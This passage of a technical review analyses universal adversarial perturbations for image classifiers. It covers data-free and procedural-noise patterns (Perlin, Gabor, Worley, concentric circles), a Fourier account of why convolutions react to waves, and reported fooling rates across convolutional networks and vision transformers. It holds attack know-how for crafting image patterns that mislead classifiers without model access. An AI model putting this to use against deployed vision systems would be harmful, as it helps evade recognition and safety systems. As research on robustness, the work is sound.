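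The share of layers that Lee and colleagues found best to excite does favour them. They settled on 65% for ResNet-152 and all layers for the VGG networks, where TRM-UAP had used 30% and 80%. Deeper layers may have become more useful once the inputs had more structure. But the share for GoogLeNet fell slightly, from 60% to 55%, and the two methods use different losses, so this is weak evidence at most.

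The two explanations can both be true. TRM-UAP changes which layers the search excites, and PSP-UAP mainly changes the input to which the pattern is added during the search. A richer input could simply be a better way to excite the early filters that TRM-UAP targets.

### How much of the training data is left

Several data-free methods use real images, though never to compute the perturbation directly. Mopuri and Garg used 1,000 held-out images to decide which version of their patterns to save. GD-UAP stops when the fooling rate no longer improves on 1,000 images from a different dataset, such as Pascal VOC for the ImageNet classifiers. Its range prior also uses the average brightness of the training set. TRM-UAP checks its progress on a substitute dataset too. Lee and colleagues chose PSP-UAP's transformation settings using 1,000 images from the ImageNet training set.

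This probably matters little for the question here. Picking the best of a few dozen versions uses far less information from the images than computing a gradient from every image, and PSP-UAP is not very sensitive to at least one of its settings, the temperature in the weighting step. When Lee and colleagues used a single temperature for all networks instead of tuning it for each, the average for ResNet-152 fell by only two points. The issue is more serious for a security claim, because an attacker with no images could not have tuned anything.

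The surrogate retains far more of the training data. Its weights were learned from more than a million ImageNet photographs, and every loss in this section measures the responses those weights produce. When GD-UAP is run on VGG-16, it searches for a pattern that excites the filters VGG-16 learned, and a target trained on the same photographs may well have similar filters. The theory of shared learned features therefore predicts high transfer from a data-free perturbation, so this transfer is not evidence that transfer comes from architecture. These methods do rule out the narrower idea that a pattern must be fitted to actual photographs, or to the decision boundaries around them, before it can transfer.

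The target's training also matters. In a side experiment, Lee and colleagues tested their ResNet-152 pattern on an Inception-v3 trained on adversarial examples from several networks, and it fooled this target on 19.8% of photographs. PSP-UAP patterns from three other surrogates had fooled an ordinary Inception-v3 on 42.3% to 50.7%. The comparison is rough because the surrogates differ, but changing the target's training without changing its architecture seems to have removed more than half of the effect.

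A surrogate with random weights would be the natural control here. The experiments with Fast Feature Fool, GD-UAP, TRM-UAP and PSP-UAP all start from trained networks, although most parts of these methods would work without training. GD-UAP's loss, for example, needs only layers that respond to an input, and random filters do that too. Class impressions are the one method here that would not work, because an untrained network has learned nothing about the classes.

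## Patterns made without any surrogate network

An attacker who draws a pattern from a formula needs no surrogate, trained or untrained. Tsuzuku and Sato, for example, use single waves. Most other work uses formulas from computer graphics, where programs use procedural noise to draw natural-looking textures without storing images.

### How Perlin and Gabor noise work

In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, de Maupeou and colleagues (2018) noticed that universal perturbations computed on trained networks look much like procedural noise textures, so they tried two kinds of procedural noise as perturbations.

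Perlin noise starts from a grid laid over the image, with a random direction, like a small arrow, at each grid point. For each pixel, the program takes the four nearest grid points and measures how far the pixel lies ahead of or behind each arrow. It then blends the four numbers smoothly, which gives a landscape of gentle hills and hollows. It can add up to three finer layers, each with twice the frequency of the one before, and it passes the total S through a sine:

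G(x, y) = sin( 2π × φ × S(x, y) ).

The sine turns the slopes into bands, like contour lines on a map. If φ is 36 and S rises by 0.5 between two places, the pattern goes through 18 cycles of light and dark between them. Four numbers control the result: the horizontal and vertical spacing of the grid, the number of layers, and φ, which has the most effect on how fine the bands are. Unequal spacings stretch the pattern along one axis, but none of the four numbers sets an angle.

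Gabor noise is built from a small patch of stripes that fades out from its centre:

g(x, y) = exp( −πσ²(x² + y²) ) × cos( (2π/λ) × (x cos ω + y sin ω) ).

Here σ sets the size of the patch, λ the distance from one stripe to the next, and ω the angle of the stripes. The program places copies of the patch at many random points and adds them up. A fourth number, from 1 to 12, sets how many directions the stripes take. With 1 they all run the same way, and larger values make the texture more even in all directions. Finally, the program adjusts the contrast so that the stripes range from full light to full dark everywhere.

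Neither formula uses photographs or network weights, but Co and colleagues chose these textures because they resembled perturbations that other researchers had computed on trained networks. Gabor patches also resemble the filters that such networks learn in their first layers.

### The average pattern and the best one

Co and colleagues generated 1,000 Perlin and 1,000 Gabor patterns with random settings and added each to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, changing no pixel value by more than 16 out of 255. They tested the patterns on VGG-19, ResNet-50, Inception v3, Inception-ResNet v2 and a version of Inception-ResNet v2 with extra training on adversarial examples. As a baseline, they used 10,000 random noise patterns in which every value is either −16 or +16.

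Their measure, universal evasion, is the share of photographs that the network labels wrongly once the pattern is added. It includes the photographs that the network gets wrong anyway, between 20% and 29% here, so it needs a correction before it can be compared with the fooling rates in the earlier sections. Subtracting the error rate on clean photographs gives a lower limit for the fooling rate, because each additional error requires a changed label. The true rate is probably higher, since a label can also change from one wrong answer to another. The table gives the corrected figure for one Perlin pattern.

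| Target | Errors on clean photographs | Universal evasion | Lowest possible fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% | 86.7% | 57.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 77.4% | 51.5% |
| Inception v3 | 22.3% | 73.2% | 50.9% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 20.1% | 58.2% | 38.1% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 20.1% | 45.9% | 25.8% |

This pattern's 73.2% on Inception v3 is the highest rate that any of the 1,000 Perlin patterns reached on that network. The median was 57.7% for Perlin noise, 49.1% for Gabor noise and 27.0% for random noise. The best Perlin pattern raised the error by 50.9 percentage points over clean photographs, the median one by 35.4 and random noise by only 4.7. The weakest Perlin pattern, at 26.4%, did no better than random noise.

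A follow-up experiment counted changed labels, so its results need no correction. Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019), in *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, tested 1,000 random Gabor patterns at 12/255, each with all its stripes in one direction. The median pattern fooled VGG-19 on 55.5% of photographs, ResNet-50 on 46.8% and Inception v3 on 34.9%. These rates are well above those for random noise at full strength, which fooled the three networks on 21.0%, 25.8% and 13.2% respectively.

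ResNet-50 is more sensitive than VGG-19 to random noise but less sensitive to Gabor noise. If these networks differed only in general fragility, the same one should be more sensitive to both kinds of noise, so something about stripes in particular must matter. The angle of the stripes made little difference. Their width mattered in the 2018 experiment, where wider stripes made Gabor noise more effective and finer bands made Perlin noise more effective on the ordinary networks.

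### Selecting a pattern by query

An attacker can find the best pattern only by querying a trained network. Trying 1,000 patterns on 5,000 photographs takes five million labels. Co and colleagues needed far fewer labels with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next settings to try. Using 50 photographs and Inception v3's labels for them, the search found a Perlin pattern with 71.4% universal evasion on the 5,000 other photographs. The search settled within 100 trials, which took about 5,000 labels.

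The search gives an attacker a large benefit for little effort, but it lets information about a trained network's weights back into the pattern, as Tsuzuku and Sato's choice of frequencies by trial also did. Here the selection added about 14 points over the median pattern.

Some of that information is probably common to many networks. In the 2019 experiment, the ten patterns that worked best on VGG-19 fooled it on 69.7% to 71.4% of photographs, about 15 points above the median. The same ten fooled ResNet-50 on 50.7% to 53.4% and Inception v3 on 37.9% to 39.4%, about four or five points above the medians for those networks. These margins are smaller, but rates on those two networks vary much less from pattern to pattern, and all ten patterns were in the top quarter on both. Selecting on VGG-19 therefore seems mostly to have picked out patterns that work well in general. The 2018 results also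 support this, since the patterns' evasion rates on any two networks had a correlation of at least 0.80.

For 98.3% of photographs, at least one of the 1,000 Perlin patterns misled VGG-19. This figure does not measure universal perturbations, because a different pattern can be selected for each photograph. It also includes photographs that VGG-19 mislabels without any pattern. By the same measure, random noise reached 57.1%.

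For the question of where transfer comes from, the median is the better figure. It describes what happens when nobody has consulted the target.

### Later formulas

*On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2021) used patterns with fixed settings and no queries. Simplex noise resembles Perlin noise but is built on triangles instead of squares, which removes some visible directional streaks. Worley noise scatters points over the image and sets each pixel's brightness by its distance from the nearest point, so it looks like a sheet of cells.

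At a budget of about 12/255, Worley noise with 100 points had a universal evasion rate of 62.1% on VGG-19, 61.6% on ResNet-50 and 63.4% on Inception v3. The rate was 41.8% on a network designed by an automated search. These rates again include errors on clean photographs. If those errors were similar to those in the 2018 experiment, the pattern fooled the first three networks on at least 33% to 41% of photographs. Changing the number of points made little difference on ImageNet, so tuning is unlikely to explain the result. Simplex noise was more sensitive to its one setting, the spacing of the grid.

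Yan and colleagues also compared their patterns with data-free ones on VGG-19, at about 10/255. Worley noise, which is generated from scattered points, reached 56.0%. Fast Feature Fool and GD-UAP reached 51.0% and 52.3%. These two methods optimised their patterns on VGG-19 itself, so access to the target's learned weights gave them no advantage over Worley noise. A surrogate can still help, and later data-free methods such as PSP-UAP make much better use of one.

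Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, replaced the fixed pattern with a fixed filter. They observed that saliency maps often resemble the output of an edge detector. Since some saliency maps are also close to the gradient that an ordinary attack follows, they reasoned that edges might be a substitute for the gradient that takes little compute. Their simplest attack runs a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector, over the photograph and adds or subtracts a multiple of the result. It needs no network and no queries, but each photograph gets a different perturbation, so the attack is not universal.

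Warnecke and Rieck obtained better results by optimising the nine numbers of a 3-by-3 filter on a trained network. The optimised filters transferred well, and one of them was close to the Laplacian of Gaussian, another classic edge filter. They argue that nine numbers can hardly encode the peculiarities of one network. This is plausible, and it also applies to the four numbers behind a Perlin pattern. But a few numbers are enough to record which kind of fine detail trained networks react to most, and this may be a learned preference that the networks share.

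### The hybrid image transformation

The highest success rates without a surrogate come from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation*. Their attack weakens the photograph's own fine detail and puts artificial detail in its place. A plotting program draws concentric circles, shrinks the drawing and repeats it in a grid of six by six. If p is this sheet of circles, x the photograph and B a blur, the altered photograph is

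x′ = clip( B(x) + p − B(p) ).

B(x) is the photograph without its fine detail, and p − B(p) is the fine detail of the circles. Clipping keeps the change to every pixel within the budget, so some of the photograph's own detail remains.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on ten convolutional networks, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs that all ten labelled correctly. Any wrong label is therefore a changed label, so the success rate equals the fooling rate on these photographs. At a budget of 25.5/255, the success rate averaged 98.13%, about 29 percentage points above the best result of an earlier attack that trains small auto-encoders on a few images. But this budget is more than two and a half times the usual 10/255. At 16/255, the average was 88.67%, ranging from 70.3% on SENet to 98.3% on SqueezeNet.

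The attack is not strictly universal. Before clipping, the perturbation is

x′ − x = ( p − B(p) ) − ( x − B(x) ).

The first bracket is the same for every photograph, but the second is the photograph's own fine detail. The attack removes this detail, such as a cat's fur or a bird's feathers, so different photographs receive different perturbations. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that skips this step and adds the same circles to the untouched photograph. At 16/255 it still succeeded on 84.72% of photographs, four percentage points fewer than the full attack. The fixed pattern, which is computed without any network, therefore accounts for nearly all of the attack's success.

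The pattern's appearance affects its success. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the circles with the fine detail of real photographs, the average success at 16/255 fell to 25.7% for a robin and 39.0% for a flower head. They attribute the difference to the circles' smooth continuous lines, close spacing and repetition across the image. In a separate test, noise that kept one value along each row was more successful than noise that varied from pixel to pixel. Strength may also explain part of the gap, because the fine detail of a photograph is usually fainter than sharply drawn lines and may not use the whole budget.

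The selection problem also arises here, in a milder form. Zhang and colleagues compared shapes, grid sizes and numbers of circles by their success on the ten target networks, then reported the best combination on the same ten. The exact choice made little difference on these networks, since success levelled off beyond a four-by-four grid and about eight circles. It mattered much more on three adversarially trained networks, where a coarser two-by-two grid gave success rates of 48% to 62%, while a fine grid of rhombuses averaged only 6.6%.

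A fairer test used nine networks that identify bird species, car models and aircraft types, with most settings unchanged. At 10/255, the attack succeeded on 38.9% of images on average.

### What the trained targets contribute

These experiments show that a pattern can mislead many networks even when it was made without a surrogate's learned features. The target networks' own learned features may still contribute to the effect. Co and colleagues attribute the similar effect across networks to shared training data, learning algorithms and convolutional design, but their experiment cannot separate the three.

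The wrong labels suggest that learned textures play a part. Of the images that ResNet-152 misclassified when Zhang and colleagues' circles were added, it labelled 76% "shower curtain". The most common wrong label was "spider web" for VGG-19, "peacock" for DenseNet-121 and "bottlecap" for SqueezeNet. Disturbance alone would be unlikely to produce so many labels for things with rings or repeated round markings, so the networks must have learned to connect such textures with these labels.

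The evidence is more mixed for Perlin and Gabor noise. Perlin patterns often led networks to answer "brain coral", "maze" or "shower curtain", but for about 80% of the patterns, no single label was given to more than a tenth of the photographs. Co and colleagues conclude that the patterns excite generic low-level features instead of imitating particular objects. However, networks usually learn generic features, such as edge detectors, too. Co and colleagues also found that three quarters of the Perlin patterns at least halved the accuracy score of YOLO v3, a network that locates objects, and argue that a bias towards texture cannot fully explain the patterns' effect.

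Comparing networks with the same architecture but different training gives a clearer answer. Zhang and colleagues' circles misled an ordinary ResNet-152 on 87.6% of photographs. An adversarially trained ResNet-152 mislabelled 14.5% of the clean photographs and 20.7% of the altered ones, a difference of about six points, even with a grid chosen to suit such networks. Convolutional design is therefore not enough to make a network vulnerable to this pattern. The design could still be the source of the vulnerability if ordinary training leaves that vulnerability in place and adversarial training suppresses it.

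If learned texture detectors are responsible, a network that has learned to ignore texture should react differently. The nearest test used optimised perturbations rather than procedural noise. *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models* (Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2019) compared ordinary networks with a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, whose photographs keep their shapes but have misleading textures painted over them. At 10/255, a pattern made on an ordinary ResNet-50 raised the Stylized-ImageNet network's error rate from 39.8% to only 48.3%. The same pattern raised VGG-19's error rate from probably about 30% to 68.2%. It therefore transferred far better to a different architecture trained on the same photographs than to the same architecture trained on different textures.

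However, the network trained on altered textures was not robust. A pattern made on it raised that network's error rate to 92.4% and the ordinary ResNet-50's from 23.9% to 56.5%. Training on other textures changed which patterns worked best but did not remove the vulnerability. By analogy, a texture-blind network might resist the usual Perlin patterns but be fooled by patterns made with another formula.

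A more direct test would run the procedural patterns through networks with random weights and measure how much they change each layer's responses compared with phase-scrambled noise. Architecture could account for the effect if random filters amplified the bands as strongly as trained ones do, but learning would have to explain it if only trained filters did so.

All the networks in these experiments are convolutional designs from 2014 to 2018. Even Warnecke and Rieck, writing in 2026, used VGG-13, ResNet-50 and Inception v3. The rates for Perlin noise or concentric circles may therefore not hold for vision transformers or for models from 2025 and 2026.

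## How architecture shapes which perturbations work

Perlin bands, Gabor stripes and concentric circles all repeat across the image, and the structure of convolutional networks helps explain why they react to repetition. Tsuzuku and Sato worked out this explanation for a simplified network. Their proof is the clearest argument that architecture contributes to transfer, but it leaves open whether different networks react to the same repeating patterns, as transfer requires.

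### Why a convolution turns waves into waves

Take a single row of pixels and a filter that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from its right neighbour, which makes a crude edge detector. Let the row be a wave, cos(θx), where x is the position of the pixel and θ sets how quickly the wave repeats. The output at x is

cos(θ(x + 1)) − cos(θ(x − 1)) = −2 sin θ × sin(θx).

This is a wave with the same period, shifted sideways and multiplied by 2 sin θ. Using another filter would change only the multiplier and the shift, because a filter applies the same sum at every pixel.

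Part of a convolutional filter extends past the image at the end of a row, so Tsuzuku and Sato assume wrap-around padding, which treats the last pixel as the neighbour of the first. With this padding, the layer multiplies each Fourier wave by a constant. Every image is a sum of such waves, so the multipliers describe the layer completely. For a one-channel image of 224 by 224 pixels, the layer is a matrix with about 2.5 billion entries. Rewritten in terms of waves, the matrix is diagonal, so only 50,176 entries can differ from zero, one multiplier for each wave.

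Real layers have several channels. A colour image has three, and a first layer might have 64 filters, so each frequency (u, v), meaning u cycles across the image and v cycles down it, has a small matrix G(u, v) of 64 by 3 multipliers. Stacking d layers without nonlinear steps multiplies these small matrices separately at each frequency. The most that the stack can amplify any input is therefore

max over (u, v) of σ( G_d(u, v) × … × G₂(u, v) × G₁(u, v) ),

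where σ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Suppose that the stack multiplies the energy of one wave by 9 and that of every other wave by at most 4. An attacker with a fixed amount of energy to spend gains by moving all of it to the first wave. The most disruptive perturbation is then a single wave, possibly with a different strength and shift in red, green and blue.

Tsuzuku and Sato prove that the result still holds for networks with normalisation layers and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Striding changes the result slightly, because a layer with a stride of 2 keeps only every second pixel in each direction, which makes some waves indistinguishable. For example, vertical stripes one pixel wide become a uniform colour when every second column is removed. The layer's most sensitive direction is a mixture of up to four waves that the sampling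 makes identical. The same is true of average pooling, which replaces each block of pixels with its mean.

The proof does not cover ReLUs or max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each block. A ReLU passes the wave where the photograph already produces a positive value and blocks it elsewhere. The layer therefore treats positions differently, and a single wave comes out as a mixture of waves. Padding with zeros, the usual practice, has a similar effect near the edges.

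### One wave against four networks

To test how far this holds for real networks, Tsuzuku and Sato trained four networks on ImageNet and attacked them all with a single wave, identical in all three colour channels. They chose the wave with the highest average fooling rate on those same four networks. They also tried a signed version, which changes each pixel by +10 or −10, depending on the sign of the wave. For comparison, they used the patterns that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had computed from photographs, taking the one that worked best on each network. All fooling rates are for a budget of 10/255.

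| Target | Random noise | Single wave | Signed wave | Best precomputed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 8.2% | 34.6% | 44.1% | 45.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 8.5% | 38.7% | 40.1% | 49.7% |
| VGG-16 | 11.5% | 49.7% | 53.3% | 64.8% |
| DenseNet | 9.5% | 36.8% | 39.5% | 56.0% |

The wave fooled each network about four times as often as noise did. Its greater energy cannot explain this, because a wave that peaks at the limit has only 1.5 times the energy of uniform noise within the same limit, and even noise at 20/255, with four times the energy, fooled every network less often. The wave's fooling rate was 66% to 78% of the best precomputed pattern's. The precomputed patterns came from separately trained networks, so they had to transfer too, which makes the comparison fairer.

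On smaller images, Tsuzuku and Sato chose the best frequency for each network and dataset. They used a budget of 30/255 for the first three datasets below and 10/255 for the two CIFAR sets.

| Dataset | LeNet | WideResNet | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.4% | 90.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 12.5% | 48.1% | 83.7% | 56.9% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 64.9% | 90.8% | 0.0% | 50.5% |
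| CIFAR-10 | 63.3% | 82.3% | 72.2% | 50.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.4% | 93.7% | 95.8% | 72.3% |

Much of a convolutional network's sensitivity to waves depends on its training data. For LeNet, VGG and DenseNet, the rates in each column range from almost nothing to more than 70%, though they should be similar if convolution alone caused the sensitivity. VGG's zero on house numbers is suspicious, since noise changed none of its labels either, as would happen if training had failed and the network gave every image the same label. Even without that result, the digits show the effect of the data, because three of the four designs hardly reacted to any wave on them but reacted strongly on CIFAR at a third of the budget. Tsuzuku and Sato suspect that digits are easy enough for networks to find the true signal.

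They attribute the lower rates of LeNet and DenseNet to max-pooling, which mixes the waves. This is doubtful because VGG networks normally use max-pooling too, yet VGG was among the most sensitive.

The multilayer perceptron that mostly lacked such sensitive frequencies had two fully connected hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Tsuzuku and Sato published its results as maps, without rates, and did not include ImageNet. The comparison is good evidence that structure matters, but perceptrons and convolutional networks also differ in what they learn. In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020), fully connected networks reached 52% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 63% for a small convolutional network and 92% for a ResNet-18. The perceptron may be insensitive to stripes partly because it never learned the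 fine features that make the other networks accurate.

### What random filters favour

The proof shows that a stack of convolutions responds most strongly to a particular wave, but not that this wave is the same for two different stacks. A wave chosen on one network will transfer reliably to another only if it is. A short calculation, which does not come from any of the papers cited here, shows what to expect from untrained filters.

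Let a filter of k by k pixels have independent random weights w(a, b) with mean zero and variance s², and let the image be N pixels wide. The filter's multiplier for the wave with frequency (u, v) is

H(u, v) = Σ w(a, b) × e^(−2πi(ua + vb)/N),

where the sum runs over all positions (a, b) in the filter. H is a complex number because it records both a change in height and a shift. Its squared size is the factor by which the filter multiplies the wave's energy, and the average of this over all random draws is

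E|H(u, v)|² = Σ Σ E[w(a, b) × w(c, d)] × e^(−2πi(u(a − c) + v(b − d))/N).

For two different weights, the average product is zero, because they are independent and each has mean zero. Only the k² terms that pair a weight with itself remain. In these terms the exponential equals 1, and each contributes s², so

E|H(u, v)|² = k²s².

The expected response does not depend on u or v. With 3 by 3 filters and s² = 1/9, it is 1 at every frequency. The filter adds its nine weights on a flat image, which is the lowest frequency, and adds five and subtracts four on the finest checkerboard, which is the highest. Flipping the sign of a random weight with mean zero does not change its variance, so both totals have variance 9s².

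A single random filter responds more strongly to some frequencies than to others, but which ones varies from filter to filter. In a layer of 64 such filters with normally distributed weights, the total response at a given frequency typically differs from the average by only 12% to 18%. A stack of independent random layers without nonlinear steps also multiplies the expected energy by the same factor at every frequency. The small deviations accumulate with depth, so a particular deep network may respond clearly more strongly to one frequency, but that frequency would usually be different in a second random network.

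Convolution therefore supplies the family of waves, but something else must make different networks sensitive to the same one. One candidate is pooling, which favours coarse patterns. Averaging pairs of neighbouring pixels multiplies the height of a wave by cos(θ/2), where θ is the wave's phase change per pixel. Stripes that repeat every eight pixels keep 92% of their height, those that repeat every four keep 71%, and those that repeat every two vanish. This bias comes from the architecture, so it needs no training and is the same in every network with that kind of pooling.

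Stripes too fine to survive pooling can still affect deeper layers if they pass through a ReLU first. On a blank background, the ReLU turns a wave of amplitude A into a wave of half that amplitude, some finer waves and a uniform offset of A/π, which later pooling cannot remove. The effect is less regular on a photograph, because the photograph determines which ReLUs are active. Deep random networks with ReLUs need a separate theory to explain their behaviour.

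Training can also make different networks sensitive to the same frequencies. The edge detector above multiplies waves by 2 sin θ, which is zero for a flat image and for the finest stripes, and largest for stripes that repeat every four pixels. If two networks both learn many filters like this, both will respond most to the middle frequencies, and the same wave will disturb both. A narrower edge detector, which subtracts each pixel from the one next to it, responds most to the finest stripes. The frequency that most disturbs both networks would therefore depend on which edge detectors they learned, and thus on the training photographs as well as the filter size.

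### Small filters and fine detail

Ortega Caro and colleagues propose a more specific role for architecture. A large network can usually fit its training data with many sets of weights, and its architecture influences which of them training finds, a tendency called implicit bias. Gunasekar and colleagues showed in 2018 that linear networks with filters as wide as the image tend towards solutions that use few frequencies. Networks used in practice have small filters, and Ortega Caro and colleagues argue that this pushes the solutions towards high frequencies, meaning fine detail.

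Ortega Caro and colleagues base their argument on the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, by which a pattern confined to a small region cannot also be confined to a narrow band of frequencies. A filter three pixels wide can hardly single out a wave that repeats every hundred pixels, because three pixels of that wave look flat. It must respond to a broad range of frequencies, including high ones. In a stack of linear layers, the layers' responses multiply at each frequency, so they conclude that smaller filters shift the whole network's response towards fine detail.

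This proof is weaker than it sounds. The uncertainty principle implies that a small filter's response must be spread across frequencies, so the filter cannot respond only to high frequencies any more than it can respond only to low ones. A 3-by-3 blur responds mostly to coarse patterns, and random filters respond to all frequencies alike. The step from one filter to a stack also has a gap, because it relies on the assumption that the share of low frequencies in the stack's response is at most the product of the shares for the single filters. Suppose two filters each have half their energy at the same low frequency and the other half at different high frequencies. Each filter then blocks the other's high frequency, and the stack passes only the low one.

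The experiments are more persuasive. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained four kinds of small network on CIFAR-10: fully connected, convolutional with filters as wide as the image, convolutional with small filters, and locally connected, which means that each layer processes small patches but uses different weights at each position. They attacked each network with perturbations computed separately for every image, then averaged the frequency content of the perturbations. The perturbations for the convolutional networks with small filters had the most fine detail, especially with three hidden layers. Those for the locally connected networks had much less, so the fine detail seems to require both small filters and shared weights. In linear networks with filters between 3 and 32 pixels wide, smaller filters also gave the learned weights more energy at high frequencies.

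A second experiment directly tested what each architecture tends to learn. Ortega Caro and colleagues added a faint signal to every CIFAR-10 image, different for each class and confined to one band of frequencies, so that a network could classify the images by the signal alone. With a low-frequency signal, all the networks reached almost 100% accuracy. With a high-frequency signal, the three-layer linear network with small filters reached 98.5%, the locally connected one 54.7%, the fully connected one 41.2% and the one with image-wide filters 41.0%. Linear networks score about 41% without any signal, so the last two seem not to have used it.

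This result makes it hard to separate the effect of architecture from that of learned features. The networks were trained on the same images, and their architecture determined which features they learned. Two convolutional networks might share a vulnerability because both learned fine-grained features, and they might have learned those features because of their small filters. The data still had to contain such features. On handwritten digits, which have little useful fine detail, the perturbations for the different architectures had similar frequencies. The frequencies also changed during training, while the architecture stayed the same. Perturbations for a ResNet-18 were mostly coarse at first and became finer as the network improved.

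Ortega Caro and colleagues trained three vision transformers, with patches of 2, 4 and 8 pixels, and compared them with a ResNet-18 whose training they stopped at a similar accuracy of about 80%. The transformers' perturbations were coarser than the ResNet-18's. A transformer's first layer applies the same weights to every patch, so it is a convolution with a large stride. Giving each patch its own weights made the perturbations coarser still. The architecture affected which perturbations worked but hardly affected whether one could be found, since the attack succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for every network at 8/255.

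### Middle or high frequencies?

Tsuzuku and Sato, by contrast, found that their ImageNet networks were most sensitive to mid-frequency waves and fairly robust to the highest frequencies. They also found that perturbations from the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack on individual images, concentrated their energy at the frequencies to which each network was sensitive, which were not necessarily high. They call it a myth that adversarial perturbations tend to be high-frequency.

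Part of the conflict is only in the wording. Ortega Caro and colleagues claim only that perturbations for networks with small filters contain more fine detail than those for other architectures, and they say that other frequencies also occur. A convolutional network could be most sensitive to middle frequencies and still be more sensitive to fine detail than a perceptron. In the experiment with hidden signals, the three-layer network with small filters used a middle-frequency signal almost as well as a high-frequency one, reaching 94.2%.

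The two papers also measure different kinds of perturbation. One computed for a single image can line up its fine detail with the edges in that image, while a universal wave has to work wherever its crests fall. This may not matter much for broad stripes, but it could easily make very fine ones less effective. The networks differ too. Most of those in the 2020 comparison had one or three hidden layers and worked on images of 32 by 32 pixels, whereas ImageNet networks shrink their feature maps several times, which tends to remove the finest waves. The middle-frequency result is therefore more relevant to universal perturbations, and it fits the earlier finding that wider stripes made Gabor noise more effective.

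### Between convolutional networks and transformers

If sliding filters were the reason universal perturbations transfer, patterns should transfer easily between convolutional networks and much less easily to transformers. Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022) tested this in *FG-UAP* with six convolutional networks and three sizes of the DeiT vision transformer. They computed each pattern from ImageNet photographs by pushing the features in the surrogate's last hidden layer away from their usual direction. The table gives mean fooling rates at 10/255, calculated from their individual results and excluding each pattern's own surrogate.

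| Surrogate | Convolutional targets | DeiT targets |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 63.1% | 20.4% |
| DeiT | 42.3% | 28.7% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks may share a vulnerability that transformers do not. The top row supports this conclusion. In the bottom row, however, patterns made on one DeiT fooled convolutional networks more often than they fooled another DeiT of the same design. Matching the surrogate's architecture to the target's raised the fooling rate by about 21 points for convolutional targets and 8 points for DeiT targets. The choice of target mattered more. With convolutional surrogates, moving from a DeiT target to a convolutional one raised the rate by 43 points.

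Universal perturbations made on a DeiT network fooled that same network on 83.5% to 92.5% of photographs, but they did not transfer well, even to other DeiT networks. The lowest transfer rate, 12.7% from ResNet-50 to the largest DeiT, may be little better than noise, but Ye and colleagues did not test noise on the transformers.

In a stranger example from an appendix, Lee and colleagues applied PSP-UAP to DeiT3, a later transformer, and to ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers. The pattern made on ConvNeXt-B behaved as expected, fooling ConvNeXt-B on 86.6% of photographs, five older convolutional networks on an average of 59.5%, and DeiT3 on 13.9%. The pattern made on DeiT3 fooled DeiT3 on only 9.5%, yet it fooled ConvNeXt-B on 20.0% and the five older networks on an average of 43.1%. TRM-UAP gave the same odd ordering.

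Lee and colleagues suggest that both methods suit convolutional networks because their designers had such networks in mind. That explains why the search failed on DeiT3, but not why the resulting pattern still disturbed other networks. The pattern hardly affects its own surrogate, so it is unlikely to exploit a vulnerability that the surrogate and target share. The older networks probably react to almost any structured pattern of this size, much as they react to stripes and circles generated by a formula. ConvNeXt-B is also convolutional but reacted much less, so convolution alone can't be the cause. Its newer design or its training could explain the difference.

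Other results on transformers are less direct. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) introduced perturbations that keep working after small rotations, shifts and brightness changes. They transferred less well to and from a vision transformer than among convolutional networks, but still scored at least 32% on the paper's own measure of robustness, which is not a fooling rate. In *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer*, Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that a universal perturbation had little effect on VGGT, a large transformer that reconstructs a three-dimensional scene from several photographs. They attribute this to the perturbation being fixed, so that it cannot adapt to the geometry of each scene. VGGT also performs a different task from a classifier, so the result is weak evidence about how attention compares with convolution.

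### Training method against architecture family

Recent studies of perturbations made for individual images cover more kinds of network. In *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on 31 targets at 4/255. They sorted networks into four groups, by whether they were convolutional or transformer-like and whether they were ordinarily or adversarially trained, and used surrogates from every group because they thought each had its own weaknesses. Transformers could still be hard to attack even with a transformer among the surrogates. A plain iterative attack succeeded on only 10.0% of images for the small vision transformer ViT-S, compared with 29.0% for PoolFormer-S, which keeps the general layout of a transformer but replaces attention with average pooling over neighbouring patches. This pooling is a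 small filter applied the same way everywhere, so the higher rate fits the idea that local, shared filters matter, although two networks are too few to be sure.

Zheng and colleagues do not say whether architecture or training separates the groups more, but the detailed results of *Defense That Attacks* allow a comparison. That paper used four surrogate designs (three convolutional, one transformer) and eight larger targets (seven convolutional, one transformer), each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The table gives the targets' accuracy under attack, averaged from the individual results, so lower figures mean better transfer.

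| Surrogate | Ordinary convolutional targets | Adversarially trained convolutional targets | Ordinary transformer target | Adversarially trained transformer target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 77.5% | 63.8% | 83.8% | 68.2% |
| Ordinary convolutional | 27.3% | 46.7% | 52.4% | 54.9% |
| Ordinary transformer | 41.1% | 49.4% | 33.9% | 48.3% |
| Adversarially trained convolutional | 22.2% | 9.0% | 34.7% | 19.3% |
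| Adversarially trained transformer | 34.3% | 23.8% | 39.5% | 6.9% |

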